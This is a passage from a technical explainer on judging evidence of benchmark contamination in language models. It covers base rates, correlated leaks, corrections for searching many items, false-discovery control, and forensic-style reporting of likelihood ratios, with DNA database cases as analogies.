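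These models classified images and purchase records and were far smaller than commercial language models, so the percentages may not carry over. But the effect of the base rate on precision is arithmetic, so it applies to every detector. An evaluator who uses a published precision figure is also assuming the base rate of the test that produced it.

### Where a base rate can come from

The base rate has to come from evidence other than the detector's score. The Royal Statistical Society criticised the expert in the Clark case for using the same data both to choose the type of family and to estimate how common cot deaths were in such families. An evaluator makes a similar mistake by giving a question a high base rate because the detector scored it high, which counts the score twice.

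Searches of open corpora provide a starting point for the base rate. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public table based on the work of Xu and colleagues, lists, for each of 24 benchmarks, the share of questions that appear nearly verbatim in each of eight corpora. The share ranges from 9% to 28% for MMLU and is zero in all eight corpora for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. An evaluator who knows roughly when and from what sources a developer gathered its data can use the figures for the most similar corpus, then adjust them for what is known about the case.

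The first adjustment is to match the base rate to the hypothesis. At most 1.8% of MBPP's Python exercises appeared nearly verbatim in any of the eight corpora, but Olmo 3's training data contained a semantic duplicate of every exercise. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for 76% of CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. Neither type of figure fits the running example's hypothesis exactly. Verbatim searches miss rewordings and translations, while the semantic search also counts tasks written independently, which the running example treats as unseen.

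Dates matter too. A question that appeared after the model's training cut-off should have a base rate close to zero, though the stated cut-off may be wrong and the author may have adapted an older question. The questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were absent from the two older corpora, but two of the 2025 crawls contained 40% of them. (There are only 30 questions, so this is 12.)

The evaluator should also check whether the answers were posted. Xu and colleagues found that the correct answer was missing for 11% of the matching questions in DCLM-baseline and 30% of those in an early 2025 crawl. If the hypothesis is that the model saw both the question and the answer, the base rate has to be lower. It is lower still if the developer removes documents that contain a benchmark's canary string or long passages from its questions, though copies without the canary may get through.

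Developers occasionally report contamination themselves. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code. It said this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's internal benchmark, though the exact impact was unclear. Cursor left the score out of the announcement and removed the data for future models.

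This disclosure should raise the base rate a lot for some tasks and very little for others. According to Epoch AI, a research group, CursorBench takes its tasks from real Cursor sessions. If the snapshot contained the finished code for a task, the model almost certainly saw the solution, though not necessarily the task's wording. If the task involved other code, or code written after the snapshot, the disclosure is little evidence of exposure. Cursor later added new tasks in CursorBench 4.0, and each would need its own assessment.

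Most developers disclose much less than this, so their silence is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean.

### Why items leak together

A single base rate for every question hides the fact that questions tend to leak in groups. Benchmark authors usually publish their questions in one file, and a crawler that finds a copy collects hundreds of questions at once. The monitoring table shows what this looks like for GSM8K and for MGSM, a multilingual benchmark built from GSM8K problems:

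| Benchmark | Crawl 2025-18 | Crawl 2025-21 | Crawl 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| MGSM | 0.8% | 72.8% | 6.0% |

The simultaneous jump suggests that the crawler found one or more pages containing most of the problems. The six crawls from 2025 contained about 16% of the GSM8K questions on average, but no single crawl was close to that average. A model trained on all six without filtering would have seen at least 74% of the questions.

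The other benchmarks show a similar pattern. In about half of the table's 192 combinations of a benchmark and a corpus, fewer than 1% of the benchmark's questions appear in the corpus, while in 10 at least 30% do. The ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's post-training data and the reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S's pretraining data also arrived in bulk.

The expert in the Clark case squared the frequency of cot death as if the two deaths were independent. The Royal Statistical Society replied that unknown genetic or environmental factors may make a second death in the same family much more likely. Treating leaks as independent is the same mistake. With a base rate of 2%, the chance that the model saw two particular questions would be 1 in 2,500, and the chance that it saw all 500 would be about 1 in 10⁸⁴⁹. No detector evidence could outweigh odds like that, even though a single download could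 put the whole file in the training data.

### A two-level base rate

A better approach is to estimate the probability that the benchmark's file leaked, then the probability for each question in either case:

P(question seen) = f × s + (1 − f) × r

Here *f* is the probability that the training data included all or most of the file, *s* is the share of questions the model saw if it did, and *r* is the share the model saw if it didn't, through sources such as papers and blog posts that quote a single question.

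In the running example, suppose *f* is 1%, *s* is 100% and *r* is 1%. The base rate for the suspect question is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, as before. The expected number of seen questions is still about 10. But if the questions leaked independently, the actual number would nearly always be between 2 and 20. In the two-level model, it is probably about 5, with a 1% chance that it is 500. The chance that the model saw both of two particular questions is about 1 in 100, roughly 25 times higher than under independence.

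The two-level version also lets the evaluator use evidence from the rest of the benchmark. Suppose that a test on the other 499 questions compares "the model saw the whole file" with "the file did not leak". The result changes *f*, which changes the base rate for the suspect question:

| Result for the other 499 questions | Probability that the file leaked | Base rate for the suspect question | Probability after its own score |
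|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1% | 2% | 5.5% |
| Leak of the file all but ruled out | about 0% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Likelihood ratio of 1,000 for a leak | 91% | 91% | 97% |

In the last row, nearly all of the evidence that the model saw the suspect question comes from the other questions in the benchmark. The suspect question's own score only raises the probability from 91% to 97%. The benchmark test has to leave out the suspect question, or that question's score would count twice. As with any test of a whole benchmark, badly matched comparison questions could produce a false ratio of 1,000.

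A leak may include only some of the file's questions. If *s* were 74%, as in the GSM8K crawl, the base rate in the last row would be 67% instead of 91%. If the publishers released the benchmark in several files, the evaluator could also add intermediate cases, such as a leak of only the training split.

### When the base rate is disputed

A developer and a critic will often disagree about the base rate, and the evidence may not settle which of them is right. Jebreel and colleagues recommend considering several plausible base rates when the true one is unknown. The evaluator can then report the resulting probabilities side by side:

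| Base rate | Ratio of 2.9 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2% | 5.5% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 10% | 24% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 74% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The probability that the model saw the suspect question depends mostly on the base rate. With a likelihood ratio of 2.9, a developer who starts from 0.1% ends at 0.3%, while a critic who starts from 50% ends at 74%. Both can accept the ratio and still disagree about whether the model saw the question. A ratio of 1,000 would bring even the developer to about 50%.

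The likelihood ratio is also uncertain, so the evaluator should vary it too. If the spread of the seen scores is 10% narrower or wider than assumed, the suspect question's ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.9. At a base rate of 2%, the probability of exposure would then be between 2.6% and 9.1%. Exposure is unlikely throughout this range, which is much narrower than the one produced by the dispute over the base rate.

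The calculation can also run backwards, from a conclusion to the base rate it requires:

prior odds needed = odds of the conclusion / likelihood ratio

| Likelihood ratio | Base rate needed for 50% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 26% | 87% | 97% |
| 10 | 9% | 66% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 16% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 9% |

This form is useful when nobody can defend a particular base rate, because readers only need to judge whether the required rate is plausible. To claim with 95% confidence that the model saw the suspect question, the critic would need to have been 87% sure before looking at the score. Almost all of that confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as a copy of the benchmark in a corpus the developer is known to have used.

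## Correcting for searches over many items, models and detectors

The suspect question's probability of 5.5% came from testing one question on one model, but an audit usually tests many more. Suppose an evaluator runs a detector on all 500 questions for each of 20 models, which makes 10,000 tests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would flag about 100 of them even if nothing had leaked.

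Extreme scores also occur by chance. Only one unseen question in a thousand scores as high as the suspect question, but the chance that at least one of 500 unseen questions does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Testing those 500 questions on 20 models would produce about ten such scores on average. Forensic statisticians have long disagreed about how strong the evidence from a match is when investigators found it by searching.

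### Suspects found by searching a DNA database

When the police have no suspect, they can compare DNA from a crime scene with every profile in a database. Investigators call a match found this way a cold hit. In 1992, the US National Research Council recommended that laboratories test further markers after a cold hit and present only those results in court. In 1996, it recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of profiles searched. The statistician Anders Stockmarr defended a correction of that size in 1999.

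As in significance testing, a large search may well match an innocent person by chance. If each of *N* innocent people has probability *m* of matching, the chance that at least one matches is at most *N* × *m*.

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, reply that the court is trying one person, not the whole database. The evidence is that this person matches and the others don't. If the laboratory makes no errors and profiles are independent, the likelihood ratio for the suspect is

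LR = (1 / m) × 1 / P(nobody else in the database is the source | the suspect is not)

The second factor can't be less than 1, because the search has ruled out other possible culprits. Suppose each of a million men is equally likely to be the culprit, and the database contains 10,000 of them. If the suspect is innocent, there is a 99% chance that the culprit is outside the database, so the search strengthens the evidence by about 1%.

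Balding and Donnelly also imagine a database of everyone on earth. A single match would prove who left the DNA, but multiplying the match probability by the size of the database would make that match worthless as evidence. *The DNA database search controversy* (Balding, 2002) argues that both Stockmarr and the 1996 report are wrong.

### The figures in the Puckett case

In 2008, a San Francisco jury convicted John Puckett of murdering Diana Sylvester, a nurse, in 1972. The DNA had deteriorated, and the match used fewer than half of the usual markers, according to *DNA matches aren't always a lock* (Felch and Dolan, 2008). The jury heard that about one in 1.1 million people would match by chance, but not that the police had found Puckett by searching 338,711 profiles.

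Prison Legal News' *Cold Case Hits Use Vastly Exaggerated DNA "Match" Statistics* describes a "one in three chance of an erroneous match". A juror told of this figure said, "Of course it would have changed things." But the figure is wrong in two ways. First, comparing 338,711 profiles at a match probability of 1 in 1.1 million gives 0.31 expected chance matches, but the probability of at least one is 26.5%. Second, 26.5% is the probability that a database of innocent people would produce a match, not the probability that Puckett was innocent. Confusing the two is the prosecutor's fallacy, although here the error favors the defendant.

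Ayres and Nalebuff, in *The Rule of Probabilities*, object that experts give juries only pieces of the calculation. The murder took place in 1972 and a witness described the attacker as a white man, so a match with a woman, a man of another race, or someone who was a child at the time would have been an obvious coincidence. They estimate that about 35,325 of the profiles in the database belonged to white men old enough to have committed the murder. They expect 0.032 chance matches among these men, and divide the one observed match by this number to get a ratio of 31 to 1. The estimate is rough because they had no access to the database and used prison and census figures instead.

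### Two ratios that lead to the same probability

The ratio of 31 answers the question "Is the source among these 35,325 men?" For the question "Is Puckett the source?", the ratio is at least 1.1 million. Suppose that the other evidence gave a 20% chance that the source was in this group and did not favor any of the men over the others. The two calculations are then:

| Question | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
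|---|---|---|---|
| Is the source in the group? | 1 to 4 | 31 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Is Puckett the source? | About 1 to 177,000 | 1.1 million / 0.8 = 1.375 million | 7.8 to 1 |

Both give a probability of 89%. They must agree because the search has excluded everyone else in the group, so the source is in the group only if he is Puckett. *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* also proposes using posterior odds to resolve the dispute.

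Balding and Donnelly are therefore right about the ratio for a named suspect. The danger of a cold hit is that the jury may combine this huge ratio with a base rate that suits an ordinary suspect, someone the police already had reasons to investigate. Type Investigations' *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010) reports that the police in the Puckett case once had another lead suspect, Robert Baker. Evidence against Baker would lower the 20%.

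The correction hardly matters when a chance match is extremely unlikely. In *People v. Nelson*, a cold-hit case before the Supreme Court of California, the match probability was one in 930 sextillion. Multiplying that by a million profiles would still leave one in 930 quadrillion. Detector scores are far weaker evidence, so an evaluator has to be much more careful about what a ratio measures.

### "Is this item seen?" and "Is anything here seen?"

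If exactly one member of a group is the source, and each member is equally likely to be that source, the likelihood ratio for "the source is in the group" is the average of the members' individual ratios. In the Puckett case, one man has a ratio of 1.1 million and the other 35,324 have ratios of 0, so the average is 31.

Suppose the claim is that the model saw exactly one of the benchmark's 500 questions. The suspect question has a ratio of 2.9. If the other 499 average about 1, as unseen questions should, the overall average is about 1.004. The suspect question's high score is therefore almost no evidence that anything leaked, although it is still weak evidence that the model saw that particular question.

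Different contamination claims call for different ratios:

| Claim | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The model saw this question | The question's own ratio and base rate |
| The model saw at least one of these questions | A ratio that uses all 500 scores |
| This model saw the benchmark | The model's own ratio, even if it scored highest of 20 |
| At least one of these 20 models saw the benchmark | A ratio that uses the results of all 20 |

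Choosing the highest of 500 scores doesn't change the suspect question's ratio of 2.9, provided the two score curves are right. But the highest score often belongs to a question that the curves describe badly, such as an unusually formulaic one, so the search makes errors in the curves more likely to affect the result.

If the evaluator reports a p-value instead, it needs to be adjusted for the search. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. After a search of 500 questions, the suspect question's p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.5, which is not significant by the usual standards.

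In a DNA database search, ruling out other people makes the suspect more likely to be the source of a bloodstain, because the stain came from only one person. But a model may have seen any number of benchmark questions, and they often leak together. Low scores on the other 499 questions can therefore make it less likely that the model saw the suspect question, as we saw with the two-level base rate.

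### Detectors that share the same probabilities

An evaluator can also search by trying several detectors and keeping the most suspicious result. If 13 detectors each flag 1% of unseen questions and their errors are independent, at least one will flag an unseen question 12% of the time. If they nearly always agree, the figure will be closer to 1%. The evaluator can measure the actual rate by running the whole procedure, including the choice of detector, on unseen comparison questions.

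Agreement between average loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++ is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests, because all four use the probabilities that the model assigns to the same text. A question's compressed size is the same for every model, so for a given question the zlib score adds nothing to average loss. Min-K% averages some of the same log probabilities.

Suppose three detectors have the running example's curves, and the suspect question scores 3.09 on each. If their scores were independent among seen questions and among unseen ones, multiplying their ratios would give about 23. If the scores instead follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9 in both groups, the earlier formula for groups of related questions also applies to detectors. The three count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.9), or about 1.07, independent detectors, and their combined ratio is 3.1, compared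 with 2.9 from one detector. An evaluator who can't measure the correlation should use one detector, chosen beforehand, or fit a single combined score on separate items known to be seen or unseen.

Corpus searches and canaries provide more independent evidence because they don't depend on how predictable the question is. The evaluator still has to check that they test the same hypothesis.

### Probing until something matches

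An evaluator who rewrites a prompt until the model reproduces an answer is also searching. OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified audit, for instance, allowed up to 15 turns per task. Suppose each attempt produces a match 1% of the time if the item is unseen and 20% of the time if it is seen, and that attempts are independent given whether the model saw the item. A match on the first attempt has a likelihood ratio of 20. But over 15 attempts, an unseen item will produce at least one match 14% of the time.

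The failed attempts are evidence too. Each has a ratio of 0.80 / 0.99, or about 0.81. If the first match comes on the fifteenth attempt, the ratio is

0.81¹⁴ × 20 ≈ 1

The match is then worthless as evidence because the 14 failures cancel it out. An evaluator who reported only the successful prompt would overstate the evidence 20-fold.

When an evaluator keeps probing one item, each failure is evidence that the model did not see that item in training. In a DNA search that tests one suspect after another until somebody matches, each failure instead excludes someone else. Balding and Donnelly show that these exclusions slightly strengthen the case against the person who matches.

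In practice, attempts are seldom independent, particularly when each prompt builds on the last response, so estimating the false-positive rate requires running the whole sequence on unseen items with the same limit on attempts.

An evaluator can also run an adaptive audit, using earlier results to choose which item to test next. Shihab and colleagues prove that this can focus testing on more informative items, but is still limited by how well the detector separates seen items from unseen ones. If the model saw 50 of the running example's 500 questions, their formula caps the power of an adaptive audit at 64%, with a 5% false-positive rate. The cap for a fixed audit was 55%. The difference comes entirely from a looser proof, since adapting gains nothing when every question is equally informative.

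### Controlling the share of false flags

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false flag. To keep that chance at 5% across 500 questions, the evaluator would have to set each question's false-positive rate at one in 10,000. The running example's detector would then flag only about one in 2,600 seen questions.

An evaluator who wants a list of suspicious questions may prefer to control the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of flagged items that are unseen, counted as zero when the list is empty. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

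1. Calculate a p-value for each of *n* items and sort them, smallest first.
2. Choose a target rate *q*, such as 10%.
3. Find the largest *r* for which the *r*th p-value is at most *q* × *r* / *n*.
4. Flag the first *r* items, or none if no such *r* exists.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the target false discovery rate is 10%. A single question with a p-value of 0.001 would not be flagged, because the cutoff for flagging just one question is 0.0002. Five questions with that p-value would all be flagged, because only about 0.5 unseen questions would have p-values that low by chance, which is a tenth of the five flagged.

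The evaluator can calculate the p-values without assuming a shape for the curves. Each benchmark question's p-value, called a conformal p-value, is roughly the share of unseen comparison questions that score at least as high as it does, with the same small adjustment as in the test of shuffled orders. It is valid if an unseen benchmark question is exchangeable with the comparison questions, so badly matched pools undermine this guarantee as they do the others.

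*A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (2025) replaces the comparison pool with synthetic stand-ins for the original texts, called knockoffs. In the usual knockoff method, an unseen original is equally likely to score above or below its knockoff, so the number of originals that score far below their knockoffs estimates how many score far above them by chance. If 40 originals score above their knockoffs by more than some margin and 3 score below by more than that margin, the estimated false discovery rate is (3 + 1) / 40, or 10%. As with rewritten questions, a clumsy knockoff makes the original look familiar even if the model never saw it.

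In 2026, Zheng Zhang and colleagues' paper *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* introduced FTD, which applies false-discovery control to contamination decisions. Shihab and colleagues point out that methods like this do not report the smallest exposed fraction the audit could have detected. A short or empty list of flagged items may only mean that the detector is weak. More than half the time, the running example's detector would flag no questions even if the model had seen all 500.

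### One clean benchmark for several models

Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, look for questions that none of the audited models has seen, so that all the models can take the same clean test. Their method guarantees a limit on the expected share of selected questions that at least one model has seen.

Cleaning the benchmark separately for each model and keeping the questions that appear on every list does not achieve this. Suppose four models each produce the same list of 100 questions, and each model has seen a different 10 of them. Every list meets a 10% target, but 40 of the 100 questions are contaminated for some model. In a simulation with four models and a 10% target, Liu and colleagues found that 36.6% of the questions common to all the lists were contaminated. Their own method, JECS, kept the share at 3.8%.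 It works as follows:

1. Collect calibration items that every audited model is known to have seen.
2. For each candidate question and model, calculate a conformal p-value from the share of calibration items that score as low or lower. A small value suggests that the model has not seen the question.
3. Keep the largest of the question's p-values, so that one suspicious model is enough to count against it.
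4. Rescale these maximum values, because the largest of many p-values is seldom small even for clean questions.
5. Apply a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that also estimates how many candidates are contaminated.

Without the rescaling, the method has an exact guarantee but discards many clean questions. The group tested both versions on 16 models fine-tuned from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using Min-K%++ and a 10% target. The simpler version kept 9.4% of the clean texts, and JECS kept 44.7%. On models built from the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, the simpler version kept 87.2% and JECS kept 93.9%. The contaminated share stayed within the target in all the main tests, including one with models from eight families. About 100 calibration items were enough.

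These tests used models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, so the exposure was recent and probably easier to detect than a single appearance in pretraining. The guarantee for JECS also holds only asymptotically, as the number of candidate questions grows. It requires high p-values to come mainly from contaminated questions, and it covers only exact copies, not paraphrases or translations.

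Finding suitable calibration items is the biggest difficulty with commercial models. Liu and colleagues suggest using public training splits and disclosed training sources, such as Wikipedia. But a model may have seen those texts many times and a leaked benchmark question only once. Suppose exposure raises the scores of calibration items by 1 standard deviation and those of leaked questions by 0.36. A p-value cutoff meant to wrongly accept 5% of seen questions as unseen would then accept 16%. Calibration items should therefore match the suspected exposure in repetition as well as subject and length.

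### What the guarantee covers

False-discovery control can flag seen items without a base rate or a curve for seen questions, which is an advantage over a likelihood ratio when auditing a commercial model. It also suits a benchmark maintainer deciding which questions to replace, because the maintainer can tolerate a few mistakes if most of the list is right.

A 10% false discovery rate is an average over many possible audits, including those that flag nothing, so any particular list of flagged questions can be less than 90% correct. If nothing has leaked, every flag is false, and the guarantee is only that at most 10% of audits flag anything. Treating each flagged question as 90% likely to have been seen is another case of the prosecutor's fallacy.

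The guarantee also depends on which other questions are candidates. Five questions with p-values of 0.001 pass in a benchmark of 500. If the evaluator adds 4,500 clean questions, 50 such p-values are needed, and the original five will probably no longer pass. Their likelihood ratios would stay the same, so a likelihood ratio is better for a dispute about one question, provided the evaluator has a credible estimate of how seen questions score.

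### Fixing the plan in advance

None of these corrections works if the evaluator doesn't know how many tests the search included. Someone who tries five settings of Min-K%, three comparison pools and two ways of formatting the questions has 30 possible results for every item, even if the report contains only one. Before scoring the benchmark, the evaluator should therefore write down:

- the models, questions and hypotheses
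- the detector, its settings and the comparison questions
- the threshold or target error rate, and the correction for multiple tests
- the prompts, the maximum number of attempts and the rule for stopping
- the checks that the audit must pass, and what happens if it fails them

The evaluator should deposit a dated copy with someone independent and keep a record of every test, including the failures. Later changes are acceptable if the evaluator labels them as such.

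Shihab and colleagues show why the plan should include pass marks. They decided before testing to withdraw a claim about predicting sample sizes if the typical error exceeded a factor of two. The typical error in their first test was a factor of 2.23, so they withdrew the claim. Without a fixed limit, they could easily have called 2.23 close enough.

An evaluator who doesn't know which detector to use can choose one using part of the benchmark and test on the rest, keeping related questions in the same part. This reduces the test's power. With 250 of the running example's 500 questions left for the test, the smallest exposed fraction it can reliably detect rises from 31% to 44%. Choosing the detector on open models with known training data avoids this loss, because all 500 questions remain available for the test.

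## Reporting the strength of the evidence

After the audit, the evaluator has to explain the suspect question's ratio of 2.9 to people who didn't run the detector. Forensic scientists have detailed rules for this kind of report, and most of them also apply to benchmarks.

### What the report has to contain

The Forensic Science Regulator expects an expert's report to give:

- the two hypotheses
- the test results
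- the background information that the expert relied on
- the data behind the probabilities, and where it came from
- the statistical methods, and the results of validating them

The conclusion is a likelihood ratio. The Regulator supplies a standard paragraph explaining that the ratio is not the probability that either hypothesis is true. ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 5* (2025) is an international standard intended to make forensic reports complete, unambiguous and impartial.

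The most common mistake is to mention only one hypothesis. *ENFSI guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (Champod, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016), a primer on the rules of Europe's network of forensic institutes, compares two statements about glass on a suspect's clothes. The first is that the glass is "consistent with" the broken window, which is misleading because the glass may be just as consistent with the suspect's innocence. The second is that the glass is more likely to be there if he broke the window than if he had nothing to do with the incident. If nobody can formulate a clear alternative, the expert should only describe the observations. A model evaluator in that position can report a benchmark question's score and percentile, but not a likelihood ratio.

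The precision of the ratio should match the data. With good data, the Regulator recommends two significant figures for ratios of 10 or more and one for smaller ratios, so 2.9 becomes 3. In the running example, the shift is known, so "about 3" is acceptable. With limited data, the expert gives only an order of magnitude and a verbal expression. An evaluator who borrows the seen curve from an open model has limited data. An expert who relies on experience alone uses only words, and readers should not convert those words back into a number.

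### Placing the suspect question on a verbal scale

This is the Regulator's scale for ratios from limited data, slightly shortened:

| Likelihood ratio | Wording |
|---|---|
| About 1 to 3 | The observations are no more probable if A rather than B were true, so they do not help to decide between them |
| About 3 to 10 | The observations are slightly more probable if A rather than B were true |
| 10 to 100 | More probable |
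| 100 to 1,000 | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Very much more probable |

The suspect question falls at the top of the first row, but the Regulator leaves the wording to the expert's judgement for ratios between about 2 and 4. "Slightly more probable" fits better here than "no more probable", because the observation is 2.9 times more probable under one hypothesis than the other. Calling it uninformative would also discard evidence that could matter when combined with other findings.

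Other scales divide the numbers differently. SWGDAM (2018), a working group of American DNA laboratories, uses "limited support" for ratios from 2 to 99, and tells laboratories not to report a ratio as inconclusive just because it is close to 1. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) describes a University of Lausanne scale on which a ratio of 50 is "moderate" support. The boundaries are conventions, so a verbal expression means little without the number and the name of the scale.

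### How readers understand ratios

Neither numbers nor words convey the strength of evidence very well. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers in which researchers gave people likelihood ratios. It also quotes an earlier review by Heidi Eldridge, who concluded that jurors often undervalue forensic evidence, understand numbers poorly even though they may prefer them, and interpret verbal expressions very differently but rank them in roughly the right order.

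Researchers can measure how well people understand a reported ratio by asking for their odds before and after they hear the evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the ratio that a person effectively used. When an expert reported a ratio of 1 million, the median effective ratio was often below 10. Some of this gap may have been reasonable doubt about the expert or the method.

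Readers may take weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. In one experiment, 64% of participants did this when they read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to one side. The figure was 32% when they also saw the whole verbal scale, and 13% when they saw a number instead. A developer's supporters could easily misread "weak evidence of exposure" as evidence that the model did not see the benchmark items during training.

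Explaining likelihood ratios doesn't clearly help. In another experiment, 13% of people who heard an explanation committed the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 17% of those who didn't. Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research doesn't show which format is best, but they recommend further testing of numerical ratios and advise against using words alone. The participants were students, members of the public, former jurors and criminal-justice professionals. Machine-learning researchers may interpret the numbers better, but the review includes no studies that tested them.

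Marquis and colleagues suggest three practical remedies:

- State which hypothesis the evidence supports, and only then how weak that support is.
- Say what the result does not mean.
- Add a table that shows how the ratio would change several different starting probabilities.

The third lets readers see the effect of the evidence without the expert choosing a base rate for them. Marquis and colleagues advise against printing the whole verbal scale, because readers may compare the case with other cases instead of with their own prior odds, but the Regulator and SWGDAM recommend printing it. The number matters more than the verbal expression, but if the report uses one, printing the scale seems worthwhile given the experiment on weak evidence.

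### Lund and Iyer's objection

Two statisticians at the US standards agency NIST object to the way experts hand over their ratios. In Bayes' rule, Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, point out, the prior odds and the likelihood ratio belong to the same person:

decision-maker's posterior odds = decision-maker's prior odds × decision-maker's likelihood ratio

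Lund and Iyer argue that nothing in Bayesian decision theory justifies the forensic practice of replacing the last term with the expert's likelihood ratio. Calculating a ratio involves personal choices, including how much weight to give each explanation within a hypothesis. In the earlier textbook example, a critic who is sure that the model did not train on the textbook would use a ratio of 10 for a flag, while a developer who is sure that it did would use 2, and neither has a reason to adopt an evaluator's compromise of 3.3.

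Lund and Iyer don't want to ban likelihood ratios. They ask experts to show how far the ratio moves under wider and wider sets of reasonable assumptions, which they call an uncertainty pyramid. For the suspect question, it might look like this:

| Assumptions about seen questions' scores | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Normal curve, shifted by 0.36, as wide as the unseen curve | 2.9 |
| The same, but up to 10% narrower or wider | 1.3 to 4.9 |
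| The same, and shifted by anything from 0.36 to 1 | 1.3 to 18 |
| Any curve at all | Any value |

The third row is for an evaluator who doesn't know the shift. Even in that row, the evidence is never strong, and telling readers this is more useful than giving them a single figure.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) reply in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* that the objection rests on a misunderstanding, because everyone already agrees that a decision-maker should not accept an expert's ratio without further thought. This answers the theoretical complaint, but readers can only think further about choices that the expert discloses. The Regulator now requires something close to what Lund and Iyer asked for. Experts must assess whether other experts' opinions would span a narrow, medium or broad range, and should expect a broad range when relevant data is scarce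 and the assumptions are controversial, as is the case in most audits of closed models.

### A model report

A report on the suspect question could read:

> We examined whether a model trained on one question from a public benchmark of 500. Under the *seen* hypothesis, the training data contained the question, whether word for word, reworded or translated. Under the *unseen* hypothesis, the training data was the same but contained no version of the question, though it may have contained the material behind it and similar questions by other people. The question scored above 99.9% of comparable unseen questions. This weakly supports "seen" over "unseen", because the score is about 3 times more probable if the model saw the question. That ratio assumes that both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, 0.36 standard deviations apart. A 10% error in the seen curve's width would put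 it between 1.3 and 4.9. The detector is weak (AUC 0.60, Cllr 0.977) and gives misleading ratios for 43% of questions. We chose the question and detector before scoring, and attach our data and validation results. The score alone does not show that the model probably saw the question. It would raise a reader's prior probability of 2% to 5.5%, or one of 50% to 74%. We will revise our opinion if the developer provides relevant information.

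The following version contains an error in every sentence:

| Faulty report | Error |
|---|---|
| "We investigated whether the developer cheated." | A detector score can't reveal intent. |
| "The question's score is consistent with contamination." | The sentence leaves out the second hypothesis. The score is also consistent with an unseen question. |
| "Only one clean question in 1,000 scores this high, so we are 99.9% certain that the model saw it." | This is the prosecutor's fallacy. |
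| "Two more detectors, using the same token probabilities, confirm this." | Their results are not independent, so the report counts much of the same evidence three times. |
| "Our detector performs significantly better than chance." | Readers need the error rates and the validation results. |
| "The model's benchmark score is therefore invalid." | One question can't show that the other 499 leaked, or that exposure raised the score. |
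| "The developer has not denied our findings." | Silence is not a test result. The evaluator should offer to revisit the opinion if the developer responds. |

### How much evidence a decision needs

A reader who accepts the report still has to decide what to do. Let *F* be the cost of acting when the model did not see the question, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it did, each compared with making the right choice. Acting has the lower expected cost if

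P(seen) × M > P(unseen) × F

Dividing both sides by P(unseen) × *M* gives the threshold:

posterior odds > F / M

The likelihood ratio needed is therefore *F* / *M* divided by the prior odds. Here are some invented costs, with the same 2% base rate for each decision:

| Decision | F / M | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the question | 1 / 20 | 4.8% | 2.5 |
| Discount the benchmark score | 3 | 75% | 147 |
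| Publicly accuse the developer | 99 | 99% | 4,851 |

The suspect question's ratio of 2.9 is enough only for the first decision. Losing one clean question out of 500 does little harm, so a maintainer can drop a question on weak evidence. Applying the same threshold to all 500 questions would remove only about two if none had leaked. But it would also catch only about 1% of the questions the model had seen, so it would do little to clean a contaminated benchmark.

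The other two decisions also depend on different hypotheses. Someone who discounts a score needs evidence that enough of the benchmark leaked to raise the score, and a base rate for that claim. The discount can be partial. If a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a leak added 10 points, it can subtract 3 points when it compares models.

A public accusation can do lasting damage to an innocent developer. An accusation of cheating also requires evidence of intent, such as records or witnesses, even when the likelihood ratio for exposure is a million.

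### How a developer can respond

A developer can try to show that the model could have come from data without the question. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, demonstrated that this is often possible even when the accusation is true:

1. During training, the developer logs the model's weights at each step and the batch of examples that produced the next update.
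2. After the accusation, the developer looks for substitute batches that leave out the disputed example. From many random candidates, it picks those that would have changed the weights in almost the same way.
3. An outsider reruns the steps in the edited log and confirms that they lead to nearly the same model.

The group could construct such a log for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method failed on outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data.

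An edited training log rebuts a claim of certainty, but it weakens a likelihood ratio much less. The log shows that training without the example could have produced the model, not that it was likely to. A developer could produce such a log whether or not they trained on the example, so it is weak evidence either way. Forging also failed on outliers, which suggests that the defence may work worst where the evidence is strongest, such as for a long random canary. However, Kong and colleagues used small image classifiers, and forging a log for a large language model may be much harder.

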